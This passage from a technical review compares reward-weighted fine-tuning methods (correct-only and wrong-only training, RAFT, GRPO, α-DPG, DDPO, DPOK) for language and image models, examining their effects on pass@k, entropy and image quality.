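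Correct-only training raised pass@1 on all three tests, but the trained model gained less from extra attempts than the base model did. It fell behind the base model at four attempts on MATH (81.6% against 83.7%) and at eight on AMC23 (77.5% against 78.9%). At 256 attempts, it solved about 285 fewer of the 5,000 MATH test problems. The evidence from AIME is weaker, because the two models stayed within one percentage point of each other from 8 to 128 attempts and the gap at 256 was one problem out of 30.

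GRPO and PPO also lost some pass@256 on MATH and AMC23, though less than correct-only training did. Wrong-only training matched or beat the base model at every number of attempts, but performance declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

Correct-only training quickly raised the share of correct answers on the training problems, and the model got all eight attempts right on more of those problems than it did with any other method. But entropy on the test problems dropped sharply. Wrong-only training kept entropy close to the base model's, and GRPO and PPO fell in between.

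The other model, Qwen3-4B, can write out long reasoning before it answers or skip this "thinking" step. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it without thinking, to see which methods would bring out an ability the model already had. With thinking, the original model scored 94.5% on MATH in one attempt. Without thinking, it reached 94.0% after wrong-only training and 93.9% after GRPO. Correct-only training did not improve it, and significantly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. The researchers attribute this to correct-only training reinforcing whatever behaviour is already dominant, even if the model is capable of something better.

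### What one update does to the alternatives

A calculation for a single token shows how variety can disappear. Suppose the model samples token y, with probability p(y), as part of an answer with reward R, which is 1 or −1. Zhu and colleagues show that the update changes the tokens' scores in proportion to:

- R · p(y) · (1 − p(y)) for the sampled token
- −R · p(y) · p(v) for every other token v

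When R = 1, the update lowers the probability of every token except the sampled one, including tokens that would have led to other correct answers. An update with R = −1 raises the probability of all these alternatives, with the largest increases for those that were already likely.

The training code also divides by the probability that y had when the model sampled it. This initially cancels the factor p(y), leaving R · (1 − p(y)) and −R · p(v). The table shows this version applied, with a step size of 1, to a point in a solution where the model can take either of two valid steps or make a mistake.

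| | Valid step A | Valid step B | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After rewarding A | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| After penalising the mistake | 62% | 31% | 7% |

Rewarding A lowers the probability of B, the other valid step, by more than a third. B's probability falls by a larger fraction than the mistake's because the update pushes likelier alternatives down harder. Penalising the mistake raises the probability of both valid steps, though A gains more than B.

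Wrong answers contain many harmless words, but the model is often almost certain of these, so 1 − p(y) is close to zero and wrong-only training barely changes their probabilities. Wrong-only training also stops changing the model's behaviour on a problem once the model no longer makes mistakes there. An entropy bonus, another common way to preserve variety, is less selective. It lowers the probability of confident choices even when they are right, and can raise the probability of implausible ones.

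This calculation covers only one sample. Correct-only and wrong-only training would have the same effect when averaged over unlimited fresh samples, because rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant. In the example, both would change the three scores by an average of +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. So the differences in practice must come from details such as small samples and several updates on the same batch.

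Small samples matter most on problems that the model always or almost never solves. If the model always succeeds, correct-only training keeps reinforcing whichever correct answers are sampled, so the random drift described earlier can eliminate the others, while wrong-only training makes no update. If the model almost never succeeds, penalising one wrong answer mostly moves probability to other wrong answers, so a single correct answer is much more informative. Correct-only training should therefore do relatively well on unfamiliar tasks and relatively badly on familiar ones.

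### RAFT can compete with GRPO while entropy falls

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is a common name for repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that RAFT can also be seen as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with rewards of 1 and 0.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with more complex methods. In each round, the model answered 1,024 mathematics problems four times and trained on the correct answers. A variant called RAFT++ adds importance ratios and clipping, which makes it almost the same as Zhu and colleagues' correct-only training. The table shows average one-attempt accuracy on three mathematics tests.

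| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT roughly doubled both models' accuracy, and RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO eventually overtook it. Entropy had fallen much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and the slowdown came once entropy settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model had stopped exploring enough different lines of reasoning.

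One of their experiments supports this explanation. RAFT++ normally stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value at sampling, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the model draws new samples. Raising this limit to 1.28 kept the Llama model's entropy steadier and improved its later results. Removing the limit, known as clipping, made RAFT++ worse than plain RAFT.

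These results don't conflict with the loss of pass@256, because accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show whether pass@256 fell. They may also exaggerate how much the models learned. Xiong and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which follows the model's probabilities, and the base Qwen model scored 41.3% on 500 MATH problems. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and the same model scored 63.2% on the full MATH test. Their prompts may also have differed, but some of RAFT's apparent gain may come from concentrating probability on likely answers, which a lower temperature does without training.

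### When one-attempt accuracy also falls

Some models become less accurate even when they get only one attempt at each problem. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models with a different set of mathematics problems. Their standard method was DAPO, a version of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit and no KL penalty.

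Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only correct or only wrong answers raised the reward, but less than training on both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, and training it on either kind alone lowered the reward, more so as training continued. Ideal reward weighting would not lower the reward it trains on. Reusing samples may have contributed, since Tang and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, compared with four in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

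Training only on correct answers caused a different problem in Qwen3-8B-Base. The model's answers became shorter until it guessed the result without reasoning. The check covered only the final answer, so lucky guesses passed the filter. The reward dropped sharply and later recovered. Training only on wrong answers also failed, because it kept moving probability away from likely tokens until the model sometimes produced garbled text.

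Tang and colleagues also question how widely the benefits of wrong-only training apply. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that it only matched DAPO's pass@32.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, also found that correct-only training harmed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and their results suggest a cause. They limited answers to 8,192 tokens during training, then tested the model with limits of both 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. The table shows one-attempt accuracy.

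| Test | Token limit | Original model | Correct only | Wrong only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 39.3% | 47.9% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 32,768 | 55.3% | 49.2% | 54.9% | 54.4% |
| AMC23 | 8,192 | 69.8% | 79.6% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| AMC23 | 32,768 | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% | 84.9% |

Training only on its own correct answers improved the model at the 8,192-token limit used in training, but made it worse at a longer limit. The longer limit raised the original model's AIME 2024 score by 16 points, but the correct-only model's by just over one. Answers that exceeded the training limit could not pass the filter, so the model learned mostly from short solutions and seems to have lost the tendency to reason for longer.

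This looks more like the loss of a different ability than a failure on the trained reward, although accuracy on a sample of the training problems also fell slightly, from 70.4% to 68.8%. But the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model improved from 28.8% to 34.0% on AIME 2024 with the longer limit, and the larger model's average on four tests outside the training material rose from 59.8% to 61.3%.

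### Unfamiliar tasks favour correct answers

Correct-only training can be much better than wrong-only training when the base model is weak at a task. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on mathematics and logic puzzles, using the base model's pass@k to judge how familiar it was with each task. The table shows accuracy on several of their tests.

| Model and test | Base model | Correct only | Wrong only | Both (DAPO) |
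|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.8% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles (SynLogic) | 1.5% | 24.8% | 1.5% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic (KOR-Bench) | 8.0% | 31.2% | 6.8% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles (SynLogic) | 0.8% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, varied reasoning (BBH) | 38.6% | 43.3% | 34.2% | 49.1% |

On mathematics, where Qwen was already strong, all three methods did about equally well. On the unfamiliar puzzles, only methods that used correct answers helped. The sampling argument predicts this, because learning that one answer is wrong barely narrows down which of the many others is right. Wrong-only training kept entropy high on the logic tasks but did not improve accuracy.

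These scores do not cover large numbers of attempts, so correct-only training may still have reduced variety.

### Open-ended questions

Many questions have no single correct answer to check. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this case by training Qwen3-8B on Chinese medical questions. The reward combined formatting, similarity to a reference answer and a language model's judgement of the reasoning. An answer counted as positive if its reward was at least the average for its group of four, so a positive answer was not necessarily correct.

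The researchers varied the weights on positive and negative answers, and the table shows some results on urology questions. Rouge-L measures word overlap with the reference answer, and the reranker score measures similarity of meaning.

| Positive weight | Negative weight | Rouge-L | Reranker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.931 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.302 | 0.970 |
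| 1 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.335 | 0.976 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.983 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.327 | 0.971 |

A ratio of one to five in favour of negative answers worked best. The results were not entirely consistent, since the two settings with a five-to-one ratio gave Rouge-L scores of 0.274 and 0.302. The best ratio also varies between studies. Tang and colleagues got their best results on mathematics with one to two, while Zhu and colleagues used one to ten and reached 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256 on MATH.

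The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. On a broader set of medical questions, a language-model judge scored positive-only training highest, at 0.783, compared with 0.649 for GRPO and 0.544 for negative-only training, but positive-only training did worst on both similarity measures. The comparison leaves out the base model, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods improved or degraded the model.

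### Why filtering does not have to reduce variety

The ideal result of filtering keeps all of the base model's correct answers in their original proportions. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that variety disappears because of how training measures the model's distance from this ideal.

KL divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. Suppose the target is 75% answer A and 25% answer B, both correct. The table compares two models that miss this target in different ways.

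| Model | KL(target ‖ model), "forward" | KL(model ‖ target), "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | Infinite | 0.29 |
| 45% A, 15% B, 40% wrong answers | 0.51 | Infinite |

Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it penalises a model heavily for missing one of them but only lightly for giving some wrong answers. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so the heavy penalty falls on wrong answers and the light one on missing correct answers. A perfect model would minimise both, but the choice between them matters when the model cannot match the target exactly or training stops early.

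Kruszewski and colleagues show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the base model's samples minimises forward KL to a target distribution, which is the base model's distribution with wrong answers removed. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL to a softened version of that target, in which wrong answers keep some probability. As the penalty shrinks, the softened target approaches the fully filtered one, but the reward increasingly dominates training. With no penalty, the objective has no term that preserves variety in the model's answers.

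This helps explain why correct-only training can narrow a model even though the target distribution defined by its filter is varied. RAFT and Zhu and colleagues' method keep drawing samples from the latest model and take only a few steps on each batch. That is close to REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which Kruszewski and colleagues place near the reverse-KL end of the range. Filtering one large set of samples from the base model is at the forward-KL end, so in theory it should preserve more variety. In Rath and colleagues' one-round experiment, entropy rose while accuracy fell, but the experiment also favored short answers, which makes the comparison uncertain. Training on a fixed set of samples also risks overfitting.

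To control the trade-off, Kruszewski and colleagues developed α-DPG, which covers the range from forward KL (α = 0) to reverse KL (α close to 1). It weights each correct answer by

(target probability / current probability)^(1 − α),

then subtracts a baseline and caps the largest values. Suppose an answer should have a probability of 25% but has fallen to 1%. Before the baseline and cap, its weight is 25 with α = 0, 5 with α = 0.5, and about 1 with α = 0.999. A low α therefore pulls neglected answers back, while a high α treats all correct answers almost equally.

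The method was tested on a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. The model was trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
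| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

With 256 attempts per problem, GRPO solved 11 fewer problems than the base model, while α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved four more. Raising α generally increased pass@1 and reduced pass@256. The experiment supports the claim that the choice of divergence affects variety. However, it covers only one base model and one kind of task, and it does not include rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It also doesn't show whether each divergence leads to a different final solution or only a different path during training.

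### Is a lower pass@k a form of degradation?

A model with higher pass@1 and lower pass@256 has improved on the trained reward but become worse than its base at finding at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. The trained model is better for a user who asks for one answer and cannot check it, but the base model may be more useful when software can check many candidates, as with formal proofs or programs that have reliable tests. In Zhu and colleagues' MATH results, the base model solved 91.6% of problems within 16 attempts, while the model trained only on correct answers solved 91.2% within 256.

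Some systems generate many answers and choose the most common one. This works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one, so a rare correct answer that raises pass@256 would not help. Concentrating probability on the correct answer can even help these systems.

Lost variety can also limit later training. If the model no longer produces any correct answers to a problem, it cannot learn from that problem through correct-only training. GRPO also provides no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. A developer who plans more training may therefore prefer a model with a slightly lower pass@1 that can still solve a wider range of problems.

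But pass@k at large k can overstate what the base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Losing lucky guesses like these does little harm. Lean checks the whole proof, which largely avoids this problem, so the drop in pass@256 there is more convincing evidence of a real loss.

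## Why do image models lose quality under reward-weighted training?

Image generators trained with reward weighting can lose variety, as language models do, but researchers more often complain that individual pictures look worse. Colours become oversaturated, objects appear twice, or fine detail disappears. In most experiments the reward still rises, so the lost quality is something the reward does not measure. In at least one experiment, the reward fell too. An early explanation was that diffusion models provide only an approximate likelihood to weight. Later results suggest that the training images and how the model learns from them matter more.

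### An early experiment with human ratings

Lee, Liu and colleagues applied reward weighting to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023). They generated about 27,000 images for 2,700 simple prompts that specified a colour, a background or a number of objects. People labelled each image good or bad, depending on whether it matched its prompt. About 70% of the images for colour prompts were labelled good, but only 34% of those for counting prompts were. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these labels and fine-tuned the generator with linear weights.

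Nine raters then compared the new model with the base model on 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine judged that the new model matched the prompt better, and the paper reports an improvement of up to 47%. Image quality got slightly worse, with the base model winning 15% of comparisons and the new model 10%.

The loss had two parts:

L = average of −r · log p(image) over generated images + β · average of −log p(image) over pre-training images.

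The second part is ordinary training on 625,000 web images of the kind the base model originally learned from. Like the reference data described earlier, it pulls the model back towards ordinary pictures. The generated images included 16,000 unlabelled ones, which the reward model scored. The table shows the effect of leaving out some of this data.

| Training images | Average reward | FID |
|---|---|---|
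| None (base model) | 0.43 | 13.97 |
| Labelled only | 0.69 | 26.59 |
| Labelled and unlabelled | 0.79 | 21.02 |
| Labelled, unlabelled and pre-training | 0.79 | 16.76 |

Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled the FID, which Lee and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding unlabelled images improved both the reward and the FID, as expected if the model had been memorising a small dataset. Adding pre-training images then lowered the FID by another four points without reducing the reward. Every version still had a worse FID than the base model.

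Another of their tests suggests that the training caused the damage, not the choice of images. They generated 16 images per prompt with the base model and showed raters only the four with the highest reward. This improved the match to the prompt almost as much as fine-tuning did, with no loss of quality, so the base model could already produce good-looking images with the right content. In a direct comparison with these selected images, the fine-tuned model won on matching the prompt, 20% to 10%, but lost on quality, 3% to 20%.

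### A bound in place of the likelihood

Black and colleagues saw a more basic problem. Calculating the exact probability of an image would mean adding up the probabilities of every sequence of denoising steps that could produce it. Diffusion training uses a lower bound instead:

log p(image) ≥ constant − denoising loss for that image.

The gap between the two sides depends on the image and on the network's parameters. When training reduces the denoising loss on a high-reward image, it may make the image more likely or only shrink the gap. Black and colleagues therefore argue that reward weighting has no proper theoretical justification for diffusion models and maximises the reward only "very approximately".

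Their alternative, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each denoising step as a separate decision. Given the current noisy image, the next one follows a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate exactly. DDPO follows the gradient

r(final image) · Σ ∇log p(next noisy image | current noisy image),

where the sum covers all the steps that led to the final image.

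"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" compared DDPO with two kinds of reward-weighted training, one using exponential weights and the other binary weights, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The three rewards were for smaller image files, larger image files and a higher aesthetic score. DDPO clearly did better on all three for the same number of scored images, and the two kinds of weights performed about equally well. The paper does not report that either kind fell below the base model on any reward, so the comparison is evidence that reward weighting was less effective than DDPO, not that it degraded the model.

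DDPO could also ruin images. When the reward was file size, long training produced noise with no recognisable content. The researchers took their example pictures from the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

The comparison also doesn't show that the bound was the cause, because the methods differed in at least two other ways. DDPO drew new samples after every 256 images, while reward weighting did so after every 10,000. Over 50,000 images, that is about 195 rounds for DDPO and five for reward weighting. DDPO also subtracted each prompt's average reward from the rewards, so its weights could be negative.

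Black and colleagues tested the effect of the first difference by drawing new samples more often for reward weighting. This improved results up to a point and then worsened them, and reward weighting never matched DDPO. However, they kept the number of updates per round the same. With 400 updates of 128 images each, the model goes through a set of 10,000 images about five times but a set of 1,000 about 51 times, so overfitting could explain why very short rounds did worse.

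### Fixed images and fresh ones

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison but also looked at image quality. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time, with ImageReward as the reward. Their reward-weighted method trained on 20,000 images from the base model. Their reinforcement-learning method, DPOK, used the same number of images but drew them from the model as it trained. Both methods penalized drifting from the base model.

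On all four prompts, both methods raised the reward above the base model's, and DPOK raised it further. The reward-weighted models had lower aesthetic scores than the DPOK models, and on some prompts they scored lower than the base model. The reward-weighted models also often produced oversaturated images, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Human raters preferred DPOK's images for quality and for matching the prompt.

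The researchers tried two penalties to prevent this damage. One adds a constant to every reward, which pulls the model towards the distribution that supplied the samples. Even a large constant barely improved the images. The other penalises the squared difference between the new model's denoising predictions and the base model's. This reduced the oversaturation, but a strong penalty also removed much of the gain in reward. These tests used a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", and 50 images per model.

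Fan, Watkins and colleagues argue that the fixed dataset is part of the problem. The reward model scores only the base model's images, so if the fine-tuned model's colours start to drift, no score reflects the change. The penalties have the same weakness because they are calculated only on those original images. When training uses fresh samples from the current model, both the reward and the penalty reflect what it now produces.

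Training on fresh samples can still make images worse. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with several reward models in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. For reward weighting, they generated 100 images per prompt and trained on the ten highest-scoring. They found that too much training damaged both image quality and the match to the prompt, especially when the reward model agreed poorly with human judgement.

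The researchers measured this agreement by how well each reward model separated images that matched their prompts from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For prompts that specified a number of objects, BLIP-2 scored only 0.565, PickScore 0.731, and the researchers' own reward, TextNorm, 0.807. TextNorm compares an image's score on the real prompt with its scores on similar but incorrect prompts, such as one asking for three dogs instead of two.

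Reward-weighted fine-tuning with TextNorm produced images that matched prompts better than the base model's, and human raters judged their quality to be about the same or slightly better. DDPO with the same reward improved the match more but made the images look worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because their human labels were mainly about matching the prompt and DDPO optimised for this more strongly. They also tuned the penalty on drift and stopped training early, when the largest number of images scored higher than the base model's, so their results show how reward weighting performs when training is carefully controlled.

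### A one-step generator that lost detail

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent case of degradation in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*. Their base model generates small CIFAR-10 images in a single pass through the network, instead of removing noise over many steps. They tested three rewards: file size in kilobytes, negative file size, and the log-probability a classifier assigns to "dog". In the table, "filtered" means training on the best images in each group.

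| Method | Reward: larger files | Reward: smaller files | Reward: dogs | FID: larger files | FID: smaller files | FID: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.30 | −1.30 | −7.71 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Filtered | 0.96 | −0.89 | −3.82 | 109.8 | 163.4 | 31.3 |
| RWR | 0.92 | −0.86 | −5.56 | 162.1 | 175.1 | 35.3 |
| DPO | 1.36 | −1.28 | −8.18 | 17.5 | 60.3 | 2.9 |
| Proposed method | 1.62 | −0.95 | −0.87 | 55.9 | 161.9 | 67.7 |

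When the reward favoured larger files, RWR made the files 29% smaller, so the model got worse on the reward it was trained for. With the other two rewards, RWR scored higher than the base model, but its images were much less like real ones. Filtering showed the same pattern.

RWR also produced files of almost the same size under opposite rewards: 0.92 kilobytes when the reward favoured large files and 0.86 when it favoured small ones. The base model's files averaged 1.30 kilobytes, so something in the training apparently made images simpler under both rewards.

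The loss offers a likely explanation. For each example, the researchers did the following:

1. Draw random noise z and turn it into an image with a reference copy of the model.
2. Mix the image with fresh noise and turn the mixture back into an image, x.
3. Train the model to produce x directly from the original z, using a squared error weighted by exp(r/τ), where τ is a temperature.

Each z has only one target in any given update. But the target depends on the fresh noise added in the second step, which is not part of the model's input. The same z could have led to many different images, and the model has no way to predict which. If T(z) is the model's output, the expected loss for a given z is

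E[ w · ‖T(z) − x‖² | z ],

and the output that minimises it is

T(z) = E[ w · x | z ] / E[ w | z ].

This is a weighted average of all the images that z could have led to. Suppose two targets are equally likely, one with black and white stripes and the other with the colours swapped. With equal weights, the best output is plain grey. If one target has three times the weight of the other, its stripes appear at half their original contrast.

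Averaging removes fine detail, and images with little detail make small files. A reward for large files gives detailed images more weight, but the average of several detailed images is still smooth if their details differ. The researchers also updated the reference copy during training, so later targets came from a model that might already be blurred. This blurring would explain both the drop in reward and the similar file sizes. A run with equal weights would test the explanation directly, but the paper does not include one.

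Hwang and colleagues did observe averaging in a simpler experiment with points on a plane. The target was eight separate clusters, but models trained with the comparison methods typically produced a continuous ring or missed the clusters altogether.

This problem should not affect ordinary diffusion models in the same way. They also learn to predict an average, in their case of the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one. But whereas a one-step generator outputs its first prediction as the finished image, a diffusion model uses each prediction to remove only a little noise and then predicts again. Fewer clean images remain possible after each step, so the final image can be sharp.

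Hwang and colleagues had to build their own versions of the comparison methods because the existing ones need intermediate steps, which a one-step generator lacks. They also reported results after a fixed 5,000 updates instead of at each method's best point. The collapse is real degradation, but it may reflect this version of RWR more than reward weighting in general.

The proposed method supports this reading, because it also uses exponential weights but doesn't lower the reward or ruin the images. It trains a second network to distinguish the generator's images from reward-weighted ones, and trains the generator to make them harder to distinguish, rather than pairing each noise input with a target image. It also penalises large changes to the output for each input. With β = 3, average file size rose from 1.29 to 1.42 kilobytes, while FID, calculated on fewer images than in the table, rose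 from 3.90 to 9.32.

When the reward favoured small files, the proposed method had almost as high an FID as RWR and a slightly lower reward. Very small files require plain images, which look unlike real photographs, so part of the increase in FID may come from meeting the objective.

### Guidance on top of guidance

Training a diffusion model on its own images can also harm it when the reward has no effect. One suspected cause is classifier-free guidance, a technique that most text-to-image models use to make images match their prompts. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler combines them:

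guided prediction = w · (prediction with prompt) + (1 − w) · (prediction without prompt).

Here w is the guidance scale, not a reward weight. If w is greater than 1, guidance exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Suppose the prediction is 0 without the prompt and 1 with it. At w = 5, the guided prediction is 5. If the model then learned to imitate guided images perfectly, its prediction with the prompt would become 5. Applying guidance again would give 25, assuming the prediction without the prompt stayed at 0.

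Real training would cover only a small part of this distance, but each round would push the model in the same direction. In terms of the theory above, the samples don't come from the distribution that the loss trains, so even equal weights change the model.

Black and colleagues met this problem with binary weights. When they trained only the prediction made with the prompt, performance fell rapidly after the first round. They suggested that the guidance scale no longer suited the updated model, so the samples got worse and made the next round of training worse too. They then fixed the guidance scale at 5 and trained the guided prediction itself. This made no difference after one round but was essential for later ones.

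*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) removed the reward by setting every weight to 1, then repeatedly trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own images. The researchers tried two guidance scales, and both runs broke down after a few hundred epochs, even with tuned settings. One produced blurry images, and the other produced strong colours and geometric patterns. The researchers suspect guidance, but this experiment alone cannot separate its effect from other problems with self-training.

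Stronger evidence comes from *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024), which varied many training settings across four image datasets. The guidance scale had the largest effect on how quickly the images deteriorated, and it also affected the way they deteriorated. The paper's remedy, ReDiFine, randomly drops prompts during fine-tuning and varies the guidance scale during sampling. According to *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026), ReDiFine greatly reduces the rate of collapse while preserving the quality of the first round. These experiments did not use rewards, so they don't show how much of the damage in reward-weighted training comes from guidance.

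Guidance is a less likely explanation for the oversaturated images in the experiments of Lee and colleagues and of Fan, Watkins and colleagues. Both teams trained on a single round of images from the base model, and Black and colleagues saw no benefit from correcting for guidance after one round. However, excessive guidance can cause oversaturation, and neither team tested whether it had.

### Does the bound explain the damage?

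The argument about the bound suggests that weighting the denoising loss might lead the model to the wrong target. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, it does not. Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Controller*, prove that the weighted loss has the same minimum as the ordinary denoising loss on images from the tilted distribution. The main step is short. If p is the distribution that supplied the images and q is the tilted distribution, then q = w · p / E[w], so

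average of w · error² over p = E[w] · (average of error² over q).

Because the factor E[w] does not depend on the network, reward-weighted training is equivalent to ordinary diffusion training on a better set of images. Ordinary training uses the same approximate likelihood and still produces good image generators, so the approximation alone should not ruin a fine-tuned model.

The bound could still matter when data are limited or the network cannot fit the target exactly, because the model that minimises the denoising loss may then differ from the one that maximises the true likelihood. But approximating likelihood more closely would not necessarily improve the images. Black and colleagues note that making diffusion training follow likelihood more strictly often makes images worse.

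Yang and colleagues also tested reward weighting in practice by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HPS-v2, a model of human preferences, as the reward. They compared reward weighting with PPO and tried several ways to adapt the model, including LoRA, which trains a small number of parameters added inside the network, and a side network, which corrects the original model's predictions without changing the model itself. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model scored higher than the base model on test prompts, so 50% means no improvement.

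| What they trained | Reward weighting | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 61.1% | 90.5% |
| Side network | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| LoRA and side network, trained separately | 70.9% | 93.2% |

Reward weighting improved on the base model in all three cases, so the weighted denoising loss can raise the trained reward. It scored far below PPO when the models were trained with LoRA, but nearly matched it when only the side network was trained. For models with a side network, the researchers tried several correction strengths and reported the best result, which may have raised those scores a little.

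The weights may have held back the reward-weighted models. With the settings in the paper, the formula for each weight reduces to

w = (1 + r − b)^2000,

where b is a baseline, and the weight is zero if the expression in brackets is negative. An image that scores 0.001 above the baseline gets about seven times the weight of one at the baseline, and an image that scores 0.005 above it gets more than 20,000 times the weight. Unless the scores were extremely close together, a few images would have dominated each batch of 64.

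Other work suggests that the bound is not a serious obstacle. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared methods that estimate an image's likelihood from the bound with one that, like DDPO, uses the probabilities of the individual denoising steps. The methods based on the bound reached the target score in far fewer GPU hours. Two losses based on the bound performed about equally well over three runs each, which suggests that the form of the loss matters less than how one estimates the likelihood. Advantage Weighted Matching, discussed below, also keeps the denoising loss but allows negative weights.

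If the bound is not the main problem, reward weighting must trail reinforcement learning for other reasons. Older training images could account for part of the difference in the experiments by Black and colleagues and by Fan, Watkins and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues generated new images for reward weighting after every two updates, so older images are a poor explanation for the gap of 29 percentage points in their results between reward weighting and PPO with LoRA. Very uneven weights and PPO's ability to learn directly from bad images could each have contributed to that gap.

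## Does passing gradients through the reward model work better?

If the reward comes from a neural network, software can calculate how the score would change with each pixel of an image. Direct reward backpropagation passes these gradients back into the generator and uses them to train it. With images and simulated robots, this method has usually achieved higher rewards than reward weighting, often with much less training. But it can produce outputs that exploit errors in the reward model, and it is difficult to apply to text.

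### What the slope adds

A reward weight sets how strongly the model copies an existing sample, while a reward gradient gives a direction in which to change the sample. Suppose each output is a single number y with a reward of −(y − 5)², so the best output is 5. The training samples are 0, 1 and 2, and the model generates numbers around an adjustable average, m.

Reward weighting sets m to the weighted average of the samples, which is 1 with equal weights and 1.47 with exponential weights and β = 0.1. A larger β moves m closer to 2, the highest sample, but never past it. Following the reward's gradient can move m past 2. The slope of the reward at m is 2(5 − m), which is 8 when m = 1. With a step size of 0.1, m moves from 1 to 1.8, then 2.44, and reaches 4.57 after ten steps.

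Fresh samples would let reward weighting move past 2 as well, because a model centred on 1.47 sometimes produces a higher number, which the next round can copy. But this relies on samples improving by chance, which works less well when an output has many parts. Backpropagation provides a slope for each of the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 pixel colour image, while reward weighting provides only one weight for the whole image.

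The example assumes that the reward is correct everywhere. A reward model trained only on numbers from 0 to 2 may have the wrong slope at 3, and gradient training would follow that slope anyway. Reward weighting on the fixed samples would stay between 0 and 2, which prevents it from finding better outputs outside that range but also protects it from the reward model's errors there.

### Carrying the gradient through a diffusion model

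Diffusion models often take 50 denoising steps to make an image. Each step is differentiable, so gradients can flow from the reward back to the image, then through the last denoising step, the one before it, and so on. Two papers made this practical for large image models. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp.

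The first obstacle is memory, since the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer at every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that this would take about a terabyte for Stable Diffusion, even with one image at a time. Both teams used two techniques to reduce it:

- **Low-rank updates (LoRA).** A layer that computes Wx instead computes Wx + BAx, where W stays fixed and training changes only the small matrices A and B. This cut the number of trained parameters in AlignProp from 800 million to 800,000 and halved the memory.
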